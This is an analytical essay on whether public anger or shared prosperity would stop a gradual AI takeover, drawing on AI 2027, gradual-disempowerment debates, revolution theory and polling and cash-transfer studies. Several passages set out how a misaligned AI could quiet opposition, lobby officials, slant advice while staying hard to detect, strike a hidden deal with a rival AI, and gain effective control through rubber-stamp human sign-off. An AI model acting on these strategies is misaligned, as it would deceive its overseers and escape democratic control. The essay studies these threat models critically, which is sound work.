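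Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that AI creates conditions that have historically come before political violence. It can take away people's work, damage their relationships and sense of identity, and strengthen state surveillance. An "accountability gap" makes all of this worse. If an algorithm refuses someone's benefits claim, its designers may have finished their work months earlier and never heard of the claimant, who has nobody to argue with. Veilleux-Lepage expects some people in this position to turn on whoever or whatever visibly represents AI. But Veilleux-Lepage also notes that people act on discontent more readily when they can identify a culprit, so the gap might instead leave them angry with nobody to organise against.

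Veilleux-Lepage also describes a "tempo problem". Labour protections, schools and regulators take years or decades to adapt, and if AI changes faster than they do, people may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless. Rapid change would make people angrier but leave them less time to get laws passed.

Even so, the article doesn't predict a wave of violence. Hundreds of millions of people have the anxieties and frustrations that Veilleux-Lepage describes, but fewer than a handful have allegedly carried out attacks because of them. Violence could also help AI companies. Miller thinks that it almost always discredits a cause, and Veilleux-Lepage warns governments against using it as an excuse to treat ordinary critics of AI as extremists, which would probably radicalise more people.

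### Protest and the spread of technology

A country can have strikes, riots and a change of government while its AI systems keep running. Protesters have often failed to stop a technology by law or by force. The Luddites, English textile workers whose livelihoods were threatened by new machinery, destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their 1811 campaign, yet the industry went on mechanising. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, although economic historians cited by Veilleux-Lepage found that the Swing riots of 1830 delayed the adoption of threshing machines in the affected counties. In 2020, people who believed that 5G was linked to Covid-19 destroyed about 90 phone masts in the United Kingdom, and the network kept growing.

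Jedlička's example of the printing press shows that even enormous conflict need not stop a technology. Printing helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed. Those wars did not end printing, which both Protestants and Catholics found useful. If supporters and opponents of AI both used it to plan their campaigns, the conflict could make them more dependent on it.

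Historical examples of resistance are also a biased sample. Many cases of machine-breaking are documented, but there is no comparable literature on technologies that caused no riots, such as the refrigerator. Researchers could run a fairer test by listing disruptive technologies without regard to how the public reacted, then counting how many met organised resistance and how often that resistance slowed the technology. Jedlička, Miller and Veilleux-Lepage don't attempt this, so their examples show that resistance is possible but not how likely it is.

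Rare cases could still decide the outcome. The American Interest makes this point with the Comet, the first passenger jet, which was safe on most flights but crashed on a few. If a misaligned AI depended on data centres in one large country, a successful backlash there might stop it, even if the rest of the world did not resist. But a single country could also undo everyone else's resistance by giving the AI enough chips and electricity to keep growing. If countries respond as differently as Jedlička expects, at least one may be willing to do so.

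## The case that a capable AI could manage the anger or do without consent

Someone who expects a gradual takeover to succeed can accept that rapid change would make people angry and still argue that their anger wouldn't prevent the takeover. An AI that advises governments and companies might calm people down by helping those who lose out and winning over skeptics. Or people might stay angry but be unable to do much about it. Only the first argument depends on prosperity, because if the public is powerless, an AI could take over a country where most people are poor and furious.

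### How an AI could reduce anger

Better economic policy is the least sinister way to manage public anger. In the invented town, the system that runs the council's payroll might predict that laying off thirty clerks at once would bring their families to the next meeting in protest. It could recommend eliminating the jobs gradually instead, as people retire or leave. It would need to know the staff's ages and plans, and the council would have to believe its forecast.

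If six clerks left at the start of each year and each cost $50,000 a year, the council would have to spend $3 million on wages it could have saved, or about $330 per resident. A competent human manager could have proposed the same plan. The usual obstacle is that one group has to pay for another's comfort. Good advice doesn't remove that conflict, though fast growth would make the bill easier to pay.

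Well-targeted compensation would be cheaper than paying everyone, but it requires influence over a budget and detailed knowledge of what each person has lost, including things like rank and routine that don't appear in tax records. If the money goes to the people most likely to cause trouble, everyone else also learns that they can get money by causing trouble.

Persuasion requires a willing audience, but it may not require wealth. Jan Kulveit, in a reply to the critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points to anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but, in Kulveit's view, influence what Elon Musk thinks. A reader of the same critique doubts that AI systems could dominate culture just by producing most of it. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he attacked aristocrats, because hardly any of their flatterers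 were as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce, so if human-friendly groups funded only 1 per cent of the AIs that produce entertainment and argument, their output might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it. This assumes that the AIs working for those groups are on their side.

Lobbying can work without changing the public's mood. It requires access to the few hundred people who write and enforce the rules, and knowledge of what each of them wants. An AI that drafts officials' letters and bills would pick up much of this in its normal work. In *AI 2027*, most of the political influence comes from ordinary lobbying of this kind. Companies have done it with much less information. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence laws and attitudes, although many governments eventually restricted smoking.

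### Trust, rivals and suspicion

An AI can't do much about people's distrust until they trust it. Voters who fear AI may elect politicians who promise to ignore its advice, which would leave it with no say over compensation or anything else. *AI 2027* largely avoids this problem because its AI starts with a small committee that has already decided the system is probably safe. Keeping ten people comfortable with a decision they have made is much easier than changing the minds of a hostile population. The objection therefore weakens plans for public persuasion more than plans for lobbying, and it is strongest if the backlash comes before officials depend on AI.

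Attempts to calm people can also alarm them. If the company offered the clerks generous pensions a week before the vote on the clinic's contract, some residents would ask what it was trying to buy. Hidden influence, meanwhile, might be discovered. If an AI slants its advice a hundred times, with an independent 1 per cent chance each time that somebody notices, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody notices at least once.

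Noticing may not be enough, though. In *AI 2027*, part of the evidence against Agent-5 is that it arguably plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, which many human advisers also do. The safest course for a misaligned AI would be to give excellent, honest advice on nearly everything, which would leave investigators very little to find.

Rival companies would have a commercial reason to investigate. *AI 2027 response*, a critique of the AI 2027 scenario, criticizes it for focusing on one American and one Chinese developer, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others would probably remain important. These companies' political influence would make it harder for the government to centralize AI development. They would also take different approaches to alignment, and their systems would have different goals.

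The critique also doubts that the American and Chinese AIs would cooperate, because the American one is so much stronger and negotiation between them would be difficult. In the story, the Chinese AI is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. The weaker AI would need some assurance that the stronger one would keep its side of the bargain. But a misaligned rival has a good reason not to expose Agent-5, since humans who learned how Agent-5 had deceived them would soon check other AIs for the same behaviour.

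If even one leading system were aligned and able to detect the deception, it could warn people. But people would still have to decide whom to believe, and an accusation from a competitor's product would look self-interested. So competition helps most if people can check the accusation themselves.

### Why angry people might do nothing

The other reply is that an AI can leave people angry because anger rarely turns into action. Part of the reason is the collective-action problem, in which people who would all gain from acting together each do better by leaving it to the others. Suppose a million people would each gain $10,000 from a law limiting AI, whether or not they protest for it, and each protester raises the chance of its passing by one in a million. Protesting is then worth one cent to each protester and costs a day's wages. Yet if all million protested, the law would pass and they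 would gain $10 billion between them.

This is known as the paradox of revolution when it is applied to uprisings. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) credits the paradox to Gordon Tullock and to Mancur Olson, the economist who also argued that growth causes instability. The paper reviews fifty years of attempts to reconcile the paradox with the fact that people do revolt. Some of them take part because they enjoy the company, feel important, or would be ashamed to stay at home, and these motives don't depend on whether their taking part changes the outcome.

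Opponents may also not know how many others agree with them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a political view that differs from one's private view. People who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (fully for the government) and 1 (fully for the opposition). *S* is the share of people they expect to side openly with the opposition. They side with it themselves if:

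F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

*F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. The model leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one person has almost no effect on whether it changes.

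In a simple version, in which these rewards rise steadily and matter equally, people speak out once *x* + *S* reaches 1. Suppose ten officials work with an AI system, and their opposition scores (*x*) are 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first speaks out, so visible opposition is 10 per cent. That is too little for anyone else to join, although five of the ten would vote against the system in a secret ballot.

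Then a bad week at work raises one official's score from 0.8 to 0.9. That official speaks out, visible opposition reaches 20 per cent, and the other official who scored 0.8 joins. The rest follow one at a time, including those who privately like the system but don't want to be its last defenders. A small change in one person's opinion has raised open opposition from one official to ten. But if the official with 0.6 had scored 0.5, open opposition would have stopped at four.

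Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

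This theory only partly supports the case for AI takeover. It explains how an AI could keep power that most people privately resent, but it also means that a calm public might turn on the AI with almost no warning. An AI that could read people's private messages would know far more about them than the Shah did, but in the example it would still have to predict whether one person's feelings were at 0.5 or 0.6. Kuran chose cases in which a revolution happened, so they don't show how often revolutions happen. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests the model with computer simulations of interacting people, treats such cascades as possible but rare.

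It is also doubtful that much of the opposition to AI is hidden. Most Americans freely tell pollsters about their worries, and a secret ballot removes the social risk. Preference falsification is more likely among people whose careers depend on AI, or about claims that sound eccentric. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers discussed the idea that AI could cause human extinction for years, but that it was largely absent from the Senate floor until politicians such as Bernie Sanders began to treat it as something they could say. This looks like Kuran's mechanism, but some of these politicians may have changed their minds. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and there was no large public backlash for him to join.

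### States that no longer need their citizens

Even a well-organised public needs some way to make a government listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to do the work, pay the taxes and fill the army. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also depend on people, since somebody has to staff the secret police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

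AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. If they also ran the police and the army, there would be no human soldiers to refuse orders. Surveillance might let the state break up a protest before it grew. People could still vote while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Governments would adopt these systems to save money and keep up with rival states.

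In Kuran's terms, public opinion matters because of the power of the people who hold it, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. If machines did the lieutenant's job, the government could stay in place even if the whole population opposed it. Similarly, the town's clerks could once have stopped the payroll by going on strike, but after the AI has replaced them, they can only protest at the meeting.

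The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments can often ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. On the other hand, oil states still need human soldiers and an AI might not, so the parallel may understate how easily an AI could do without consent.

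Compensation could make citizens weaker still. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the state could avoid this by taxing AI, giving everyone a sum to invest, and letting them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't need fresh approval every year. Kulveit's reply to this critique notes that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. The critic answers that this is already true today, but a state today also needs its property owners to work and fight for it.

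Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-equipped security force would prevent a revolution. The objection is a good one while humans still staff that force. A government that tried to replace its soldiers would need many of them to cooperate, and they might realize they were going to be replaced.

Presidents, generals and chief executives would also be giving up power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why they would let this happen. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps only dozens of people would have to agree to prevent it. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. On this view, ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but it would probably go to a small group of humans.

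Kulveit replies that formal power can become empty. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has little say in how the government spends them. Another reader answers that kings resisted this loss of power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up much of their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI. If AI companies' bosses and heads of state resisted as hard as the Stuarts did, the process would not be gradual or peaceful.

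But the critique's argument about elites depends on truthful advice, and the critique explicitly assumes that AI is not misaligned. In this kind of takeover, the AI adviser is itself taking power. A president who wanted to keep control might ask it whether anything was wrong and get a reassuring answer. Elites' self-interest is therefore a strong safeguard against a danger they can see, but a much weaker one when only their own AI could explain the danger to them.

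### How a backlash could help an AI

Some backlash might make a takeover easier by discrediting the people who are right about the danger, and an AI wouldn't need to arrange that backlash to benefit from it. After an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the alleged attacker had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* blamed years of "dangerous rhetoric" for the turn to violence.

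The same attack divided opponents of AI. According to Transformer, some of the public celebrated it, while people who work on AI safety rebuked them. Critics of AI also disagree about what they fear. A reader of *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay on how unpopularity could slow AI, notes that many people who hate AI-made art believe superhuman AI is a myth invented to sell products, which would make them awkward allies for anyone trying to prevent a takeover. The reader adds that badly informed attacks on AI have driven people into a forum for those who want AI to advance faster. But another reader points out that the forum has only about 13,000 members, so the effect is probably small.

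Differences between countries may matter more. Readers of the essay cite a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products, compared with 34 per cent of Americans. A campaign that presented AI as evil might win support in the United States but make an agreement with China harder to reach. The essay warns that AI companies can exploit public fear, for instance by directing it at China, and that a backlash might lead them to make empty safety promises or work in secret.

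The essay still expects public hostility to do more good than harm. Public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, and even empty promises give activists and regulators something to hold a company to. BP's "Beyond Petroleum" campaign didn't close BP, but in the essay's view the realistic alternative was no change at all.

Backlash could also lead a government to centralise control of AI, as it does with the oversight committee in *AI 2027*. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar danger in giving the state power to protect culture from AI, because the state would then have more control over what citizens believe. Central control would leave a misaligned AI with fewer people to convince, but fewer people would also have to agree to switch it off, and a government that had taken over a company's data centres would know where they were. Whether centralisation helped the AI would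 depend heavily on who was in charge and whether anyone outside could check their decisions.

### "A superintelligence would find a way"

Someone who thinks such a takeover could succeed can answer every objection so far by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would think of something. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues compare forecasting such a system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The comparison is a fair reason not to expect an accurate forecast of the system's methods, though one can often predict that the better player will win without knowing how.

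But chess players start with equal forces, and there is a long record of who beats whom. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a decent amateur with a full set of pieces. An AI that needs people's electricity, chips and permission might be in a similar position, and its intelligence alone doesn't determine whether it could escape. *AI 2027* concedes that its story would have lost much of its value if it had ended with an abstract claim that the AI found a way to win.

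The claim that a capable AI could manage public anger can be tested only if it specifies how. If the AI would calm displaced workers with money, evidence that well-paid former workers stay just as angry would count against the claim. If it would use persuasion, researchers can measure that in experiments, at least for existing systems. A claim about lobbying is harder to test because successful lobbying often leaves no trace, but it implies that angry voters will keep failing to get the laws they want. Someone who abandons all of these for an unspecified method may still be right, but nobody could find out in time for it to matter.

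## Do people tolerate what makes them better off?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The company explained its growth in a blog post quoted by CTV News: "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply."

American opinion doesn't fit that explanation well. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 per cent. Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out. Since then, many more people have started using chatbots, and the share of adults who are more concerned than excited has barely changed.

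That flat figure combines two opposite trends. Concern rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. The younger group uses chatbots far more (66 per cent against 42 per cent, according to Pew Research Center), so familiarity alone doesn't make people comfortable. General pessimism about work doesn't explain the difference either, because 73 per cent of the younger group and 72 per cent of the older one expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Older people may be less concerned because they expect to retire before those losses affect them.

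### Who expects to benefit

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. They found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Seventy-six per cent of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, and 15 per cent thought it would harm them. Among the public, 24 per cent expected to benefit, 43 per cent expected to be harmed, and the rest were unsure. Forty-seven per cent of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 per cent of the public.

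One would expect this if people like whatever makes them better off. But people who already liked AI were more likely to make a career of it, and the experts who answered may not be typical of the field.

The two groups gave much more similar answers about regulation. Fifty-six per cent of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did about six in ten of the public. Most of the experts expected to gain from AI, but this hardly reduced their support for regulation. This is a problem for the prosperity argument, which depends on people who benefit from AI leaving it alone. However, favouring regulation in a survey requires no sacrifice, and some of these experts might oppose a rule that stopped their own project.

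Pew asked the public a similar question in February 2026 and added a middle answer, "equally positive and negative". This time 23 per cent expected AI to be good for them personally and 31 per cent expected it to be bad. The drop from 43 per cent is probably mostly due to the new answer, since the share expecting to benefit hardly changed. The 2026 results also show how expectations vary with family income:

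| Family income | Use chatbots | AI will be good for me | AI will be bad for me | AI will be good for society | AI will be bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 41% | 17% | 32% | 14% | 40% |
| Middle | 49% | 22% | 32% | 16% | 42% |
| Upper | 66% | 34% | 24% | 23% | 33% |

High earners are the only income group in which more people expect to gain from AI than to lose. Yet even they are more likely to think that AI will harm society than help it. If AI made most people richer, they might still vote against it because they thought it was harming others.

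### Using AI without trusting it

Survey results differ on how closely heavy AI use is linked to political support for AI. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), the 18 per cent of Americans who used AI several times a day trusted AI company bosses more than Congress, by 44 to 34 per cent. Two-thirds of them supported a local AI data centre, but in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, only 17 per cent of heavy users supported new data centres in their area.

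Annenberg's definition of heavy use is looser and covers about 34 per cent of adults, but this can't explain the whole gap. If everyone who used AI several times a day were in Annenberg's group, they would make up about half of it. If two-thirds of them supported a data centre, support across the whole group would be at least 35 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the wording of the questions, the timing or the choice of respondents. Until the gap is explained, the larger figure is weak evidence that heavy use produces loyalty.

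Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of 5,154 adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Daily users were about as likely to be worried about AI (48 per cent) as adults overall (half). Some daily users may have had little choice, since 31 per cent of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and about half thought it should have no part in such decisions. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, so these figures may be several points off, but an error of that size would still leave only a minority willing to let AI make the final decision.

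People in the invented town might be happy for the AI system to read their scans but refuse to let it hire contractors without a human signature. A gradual takeover depends on the second kind of permission, which most people say they would not give. But an AI might gain this kind of power without asking permission. Thirty-four per cent of adults would let AI assist with hiring if a human made the final decision. If the human approved every recommendation after a ten-second look, the AI would effectively be choosing the staff without anyone breaking the rule.

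### Why opinion is warmer in China

Other countries show that widespread hostility to AI is not inevitable. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, although 52 per cent said the products made them nervous. In a survey by Ipsos (2026), 83 per cent of people in China were excited about AI and 77 per cent expected it to improve the economy. In Australia, 36 per cent were excited and 67 per cent were nervous.

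ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* gives an explanation that favours the prosperity argument. Chinese people have spent about fifty years getting richer while new technology arrived, and most have a better material life than their parents had. Wang Hanyang, a writer and AI entrepreneur, spoke to ChinaTalk from a remote town in Yunnan that had only recently got its highway. The call went over a broadband network that now reaches 98 per cent of China's severely impoverished villages. Wang thinks people there truly believe that technology is good. If so, AI is benefiting from the goodwill people already felt because of roads and cheap phones. An AI company couldn't create that kind of goodwill with two good years in a country where wages had stagnated for decades.

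But there are other explanations. By ChinaTalk's rough estimate, 72 per cent of Chinese workers do jobs that need their physical presence, compared with 47 per cent of American workers, so today's AI threatens a smaller share of Chinese jobs. State propaganda has also made AI a matter of national pride. And because Chinese workers can't form independent unions or vote the government out, they may see little point in forming objections to AI.

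Residents of Guizhou, a province with many data centres, seem to put up with them without gaining much. A student who did research there repeatedly heard that the centres had "pretty much no impact to ordinary people like us". Temporary workers build them, outsiders get the technical jobs, and young people still leave. Prosperity therefore doesn't explain the residents' acquiescence. Homeowners have weak property rights, and village heads can lease out land without residents' real consent.

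China has restrictions on AI even though people there are enthusiastic about it. A company in Hangzhou demoted a worker from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month, claiming that AI could do the job, and fired the worker for refusing. The courts ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan and ruled that AI's lower cost was not in itself a lawful reason to dismiss someone. Ipsos found that 79 per cent of people in China use AI tools that they don't always trust. People can also be excited about AI and still fear its effect on work. In South Korea, Ipsos found that 74 per cent were excited about AI but only 14 per cent thought it would improve the job market.

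The goodwill may not last either. ChinaTalk reports that China's economic growth has slowed and that many young people doubt they will live better than their parents. Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users and found that nearly 80 per cent worried that AI would devalue their skills, and that younger people were more anxious about their occupations.

### Does money buy political support?

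Surveys of AI users can't easily separate the effect of gaining from the effect of being the sort of person who gains. Economists have come closer to doing so by studying cash payments. After a severe economic crisis in 2001 and 2002, a new government in Uruguay launched PANES, a programme that paid poor households a monthly sum for about two and a half years. Officials gave each household a score based on its circumstances, and only households on the poorer side of a cut-off qualified. Households just above and below it were otherwise nearly identical, so any large difference between them probably came from the money.

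Using this method, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) found in *Government transfers and political support* that households that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. The effect persisted after the programme ended. Ribeiro (2020) reports in *How do transfer policies affect support for the Government?* that the sample was 2,232 families. In an earlier draft, Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2009) reported a larger effect among poorer households.

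Voters know little about politicians, and the economists suggest that they may treat a payment as information about what a politician is like, rather than simply feel grateful for it. That would help explain why support outlasted the money, because people don't forget what they have learned when the payments stop. If AI made a country rich enough to pay everyone a dividend, people might take the cheque as evidence that their government was generous, without learning anything about AI.

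This may still be enough for a misaligned AI. If voters reward a government that depends on AI and wants to keep it, the AI stays in place. A popular politician who protects AI could take the credit for people's gains, so people may not have to credit AI itself, contrary to the prosperity argument. But the next government might be less friendly to AI.

The effect in Uruguay was also limited. Twelve percentage points could easily decide an election, but most critics of a deeply unpopular government would remain critics. If the effect carried over to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, the company's approval rating would rise only from 25 to 37 per cent.

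In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, however, Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera (2020) found no effect of two large Mexican programmes on votes for incumbents. They used a very large randomised experiment to study Seguro Popular, which gave health insurance to people who had none. They also reanalysed earlier studies of Progresa, which paid poor families whose children went to school and had health check-ups. They reached their result after correcting the data and the statistical methods.

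Both programmes followed fixed rules and had support from all the major parties, so voters had little reason to reward one party for them. In Uruguay, by contrast, everyone could see which government had started the payments. That would explain the different results, but so might the way the studies measured support. The Uruguayan study asked people which government they preferred, while the Mexican one looked at how they voted, and it is easier to tell an interviewer you like the government than to change your vote.

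Seguro Popular is a particularly useful comparison for the town's clinic. Health insurance is a large, practical benefit, and it could still fail to win votes for whoever was in office when it arrived. But the study measured support for politicians, not the health service itself. Patients might have fiercely defended the clinics if somebody had tried to close them, and that would matter more to an AI that ran them.

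Being better off might also calm people even if they aren't grateful to anyone for it. David Broockman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, using a cash trial run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman has helped fund. For three years, 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The extra money made little or no difference to people's political participation or to most of their political views.

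This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that modest comfort makes people lose interest in politics, because the trial assigned the money at random and the sums were large for people on low incomes. But the participants knew the payments would end, and their neighbours were no richer than before. The trial can't show how a whole country would behave after AI had permanently tripled everyone's income, and it didn't test whether recipients would give an AI more power.

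### When a payment looks like a bribe

In 1993 the Swiss government was considering a nuclear waste site in the small town of Wolfenschiessen. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) describes interviews with about 300 residents shortly before a referendum. When the interviewers first asked whether residents would accept the site, 50.8 per cent said yes. When they asked again with an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. So at least half of those who would have accepted the site without payment refused it when offered money. When the interviewers raised the offer, only one person who had refused changed their mind.

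Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money crowded out a sense of duty. Many residents were ready to do their part because the country had to put its waste somewhere, but the offer made accepting the site feel like a sale, which they didn't want. Few residents said they took the generous offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than officials admitted, which is another possible explanation.

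People would have reason to see a payment from an AI company as a bribe, especially if it came just before a vote on giving the company's system more power. If the money instead came from a tax on all AI companies, passed years earlier and paid out to everyone regardless of how their town voted, it would look much less like a bribe. It could even seem like a right, because nobody would be asking for anything in return.

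The Swiss result may still overstate the danger for AI companies. Payment can crowd out a sense of duty only if people have one, and hardly anyone thinks they have a duty to accept an AI system in the council offices. Where people treat a project as ordinary business, they may ask for a better price. The interviews were also hypothetical. When Wolfenschiessen was offered a large annual payment in 1994, it voted for the site. Voters elsewhere in the canton of Nidwalden, most of whom stood to gain much less, blocked it in 1995.

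### Gains that people earn

The best support for the prosperity argument comes from the wages of people who work with computers. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (2022), Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared changes in their finances and politics with the growth of computer equipment and software in their industries. Workers with middle or high levels of education did better financially as their industries became more digital. They also became more likely to vote, to support the party in government and to support the Conservatives.

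These people might be office managers whose pay rose a bit faster because of better software. They are not billionaires or engineers at technology companies. They probably never felt grateful to the software, but their rising income gave them a reason to keep things as they were, and there were enough of them to steady the political system. This evidence suggests that prosperity can lead people to acquiesce even if nobody credits technology with it, so the prosperity argument requires less than it seems to.

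This is hard to reconcile with the OpenResearch trial, where money changed very little. The trial has the stronger design because it assigned the money at random, whereas workers in fast-digitalising industries may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully measure. But the gains also differed in kind. Unlike a monthly transfer from a nonprofit, a pay rise tends to last, and it makes people feel that they are good at something the economy values.

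If that difference explains the results, AI could produce fewer contented workers than computers did. Office software made educated workers more productive and left them in charge of it. A capable enough AI would replace many of them, and whatever they received afterwards would be a transfer. While AI still mostly helps people do their jobs, it may be creating ordinary winners who would want to protect it. The prosperity argument would then work best early on, before the dividends and basic income its supporters usually have in mind. The rise in concern among Americans under 30 suggests that many of the people who should benefit next don't expect to.

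### When gains lead to tolerance

People are most likely to tolerate AI for its material gains when those gains are widely shared and people can see them, know where they came from and think the terms are fair. Visibility is the easiest of these conditions for AI to meet. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and only 16 per cent expected a negative one. Even people who had not used AI in the past month were slightly more likely to expect good than harm in that area. But people can believe in a very large benefit and still think AI is a bad deal overall. Medical research was the only one of thirteen areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, and 17 per cent of respondents expected AI's overall impact on the country to be positive.

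People may change their minds about AI when the benefit reaches them. Expecting AI to make medical discoveries is different from having a daughter who is alive because of one, and few people have had that experience so far. The evidence from cash transfers and office software doesn't cover gains that large, so it doesn't show that such gains would leave people's views unchanged.

Whether people credit or blame AI depends heavily on politics. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans in the Rutgers surveys were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. A more likely reason is that a Republican president took office in January 2025 and embraced the industry than that AI's benefits moved from one party's voters to the other's, which could hardly have happened in under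 two years. An AI that worked closely with one government might therefore gain the trust of that government's supporters and lose everyone else's, however good its services were. Most Democrats and most Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

How widely the gains are shared matters because people who get little can stop a project that others want, as happened in Nidwalden. It also matters to people who do gain, if they judge AI by its effect on the country as well as on themselves. Fairness is harder to measure, but the Swiss interviews suggest that the terms of a payment can matter more than its size. Paying everyone a fixed share by law would help with both.

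A survey experiment could test whether an AI dividend would make people more tolerant of AI. Researchers would describe the town's AI system to everyone and ask whether it should be able to spend public money without a human signature. A third of respondents would hear nothing about payments, a third would be told that every adult already received $5,000 a year from a tax on AI companies, and a third would be told that the company would pay $5,000 a year if the town agreed. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect like the one in Uruguay. The answers would still be hypothetical, though, and people in Wolfenschiessen voted differently from what they told an interviewer.

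## Does compensation prevent anger over lost jobs?

The people who received cash in Uruguay and in the OpenResearch trial had not lost their careers to whoever was paying them. *AI 2027* makes the bolder claim, in its scenario for 2028, that generous payments and good management leave people happy about losing their jobs to AI. Nobody can yet check this directly, because AI has put too few people out of work. The best available evidence comes from earlier waves of job losses and from asking workers what they would accept.

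### AI job losses so far

US unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, its lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and Reuters' *US suffers surprise job losses in November, unemployment rate falls to 4%* attributes the lower rate mostly to people leaving the labour force. But first-time claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in 57 years, which would be unlikely if machines were already replacing workers on a large scale.

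IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count includes announced cuts that may never have happened, and it misses jobs lost when firms didn't replace people who left. It also relies on employers' own explanations. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI didn't become much less capable and then recover over those months, so some of this swing probably reflects changes in how employers explained their cuts.

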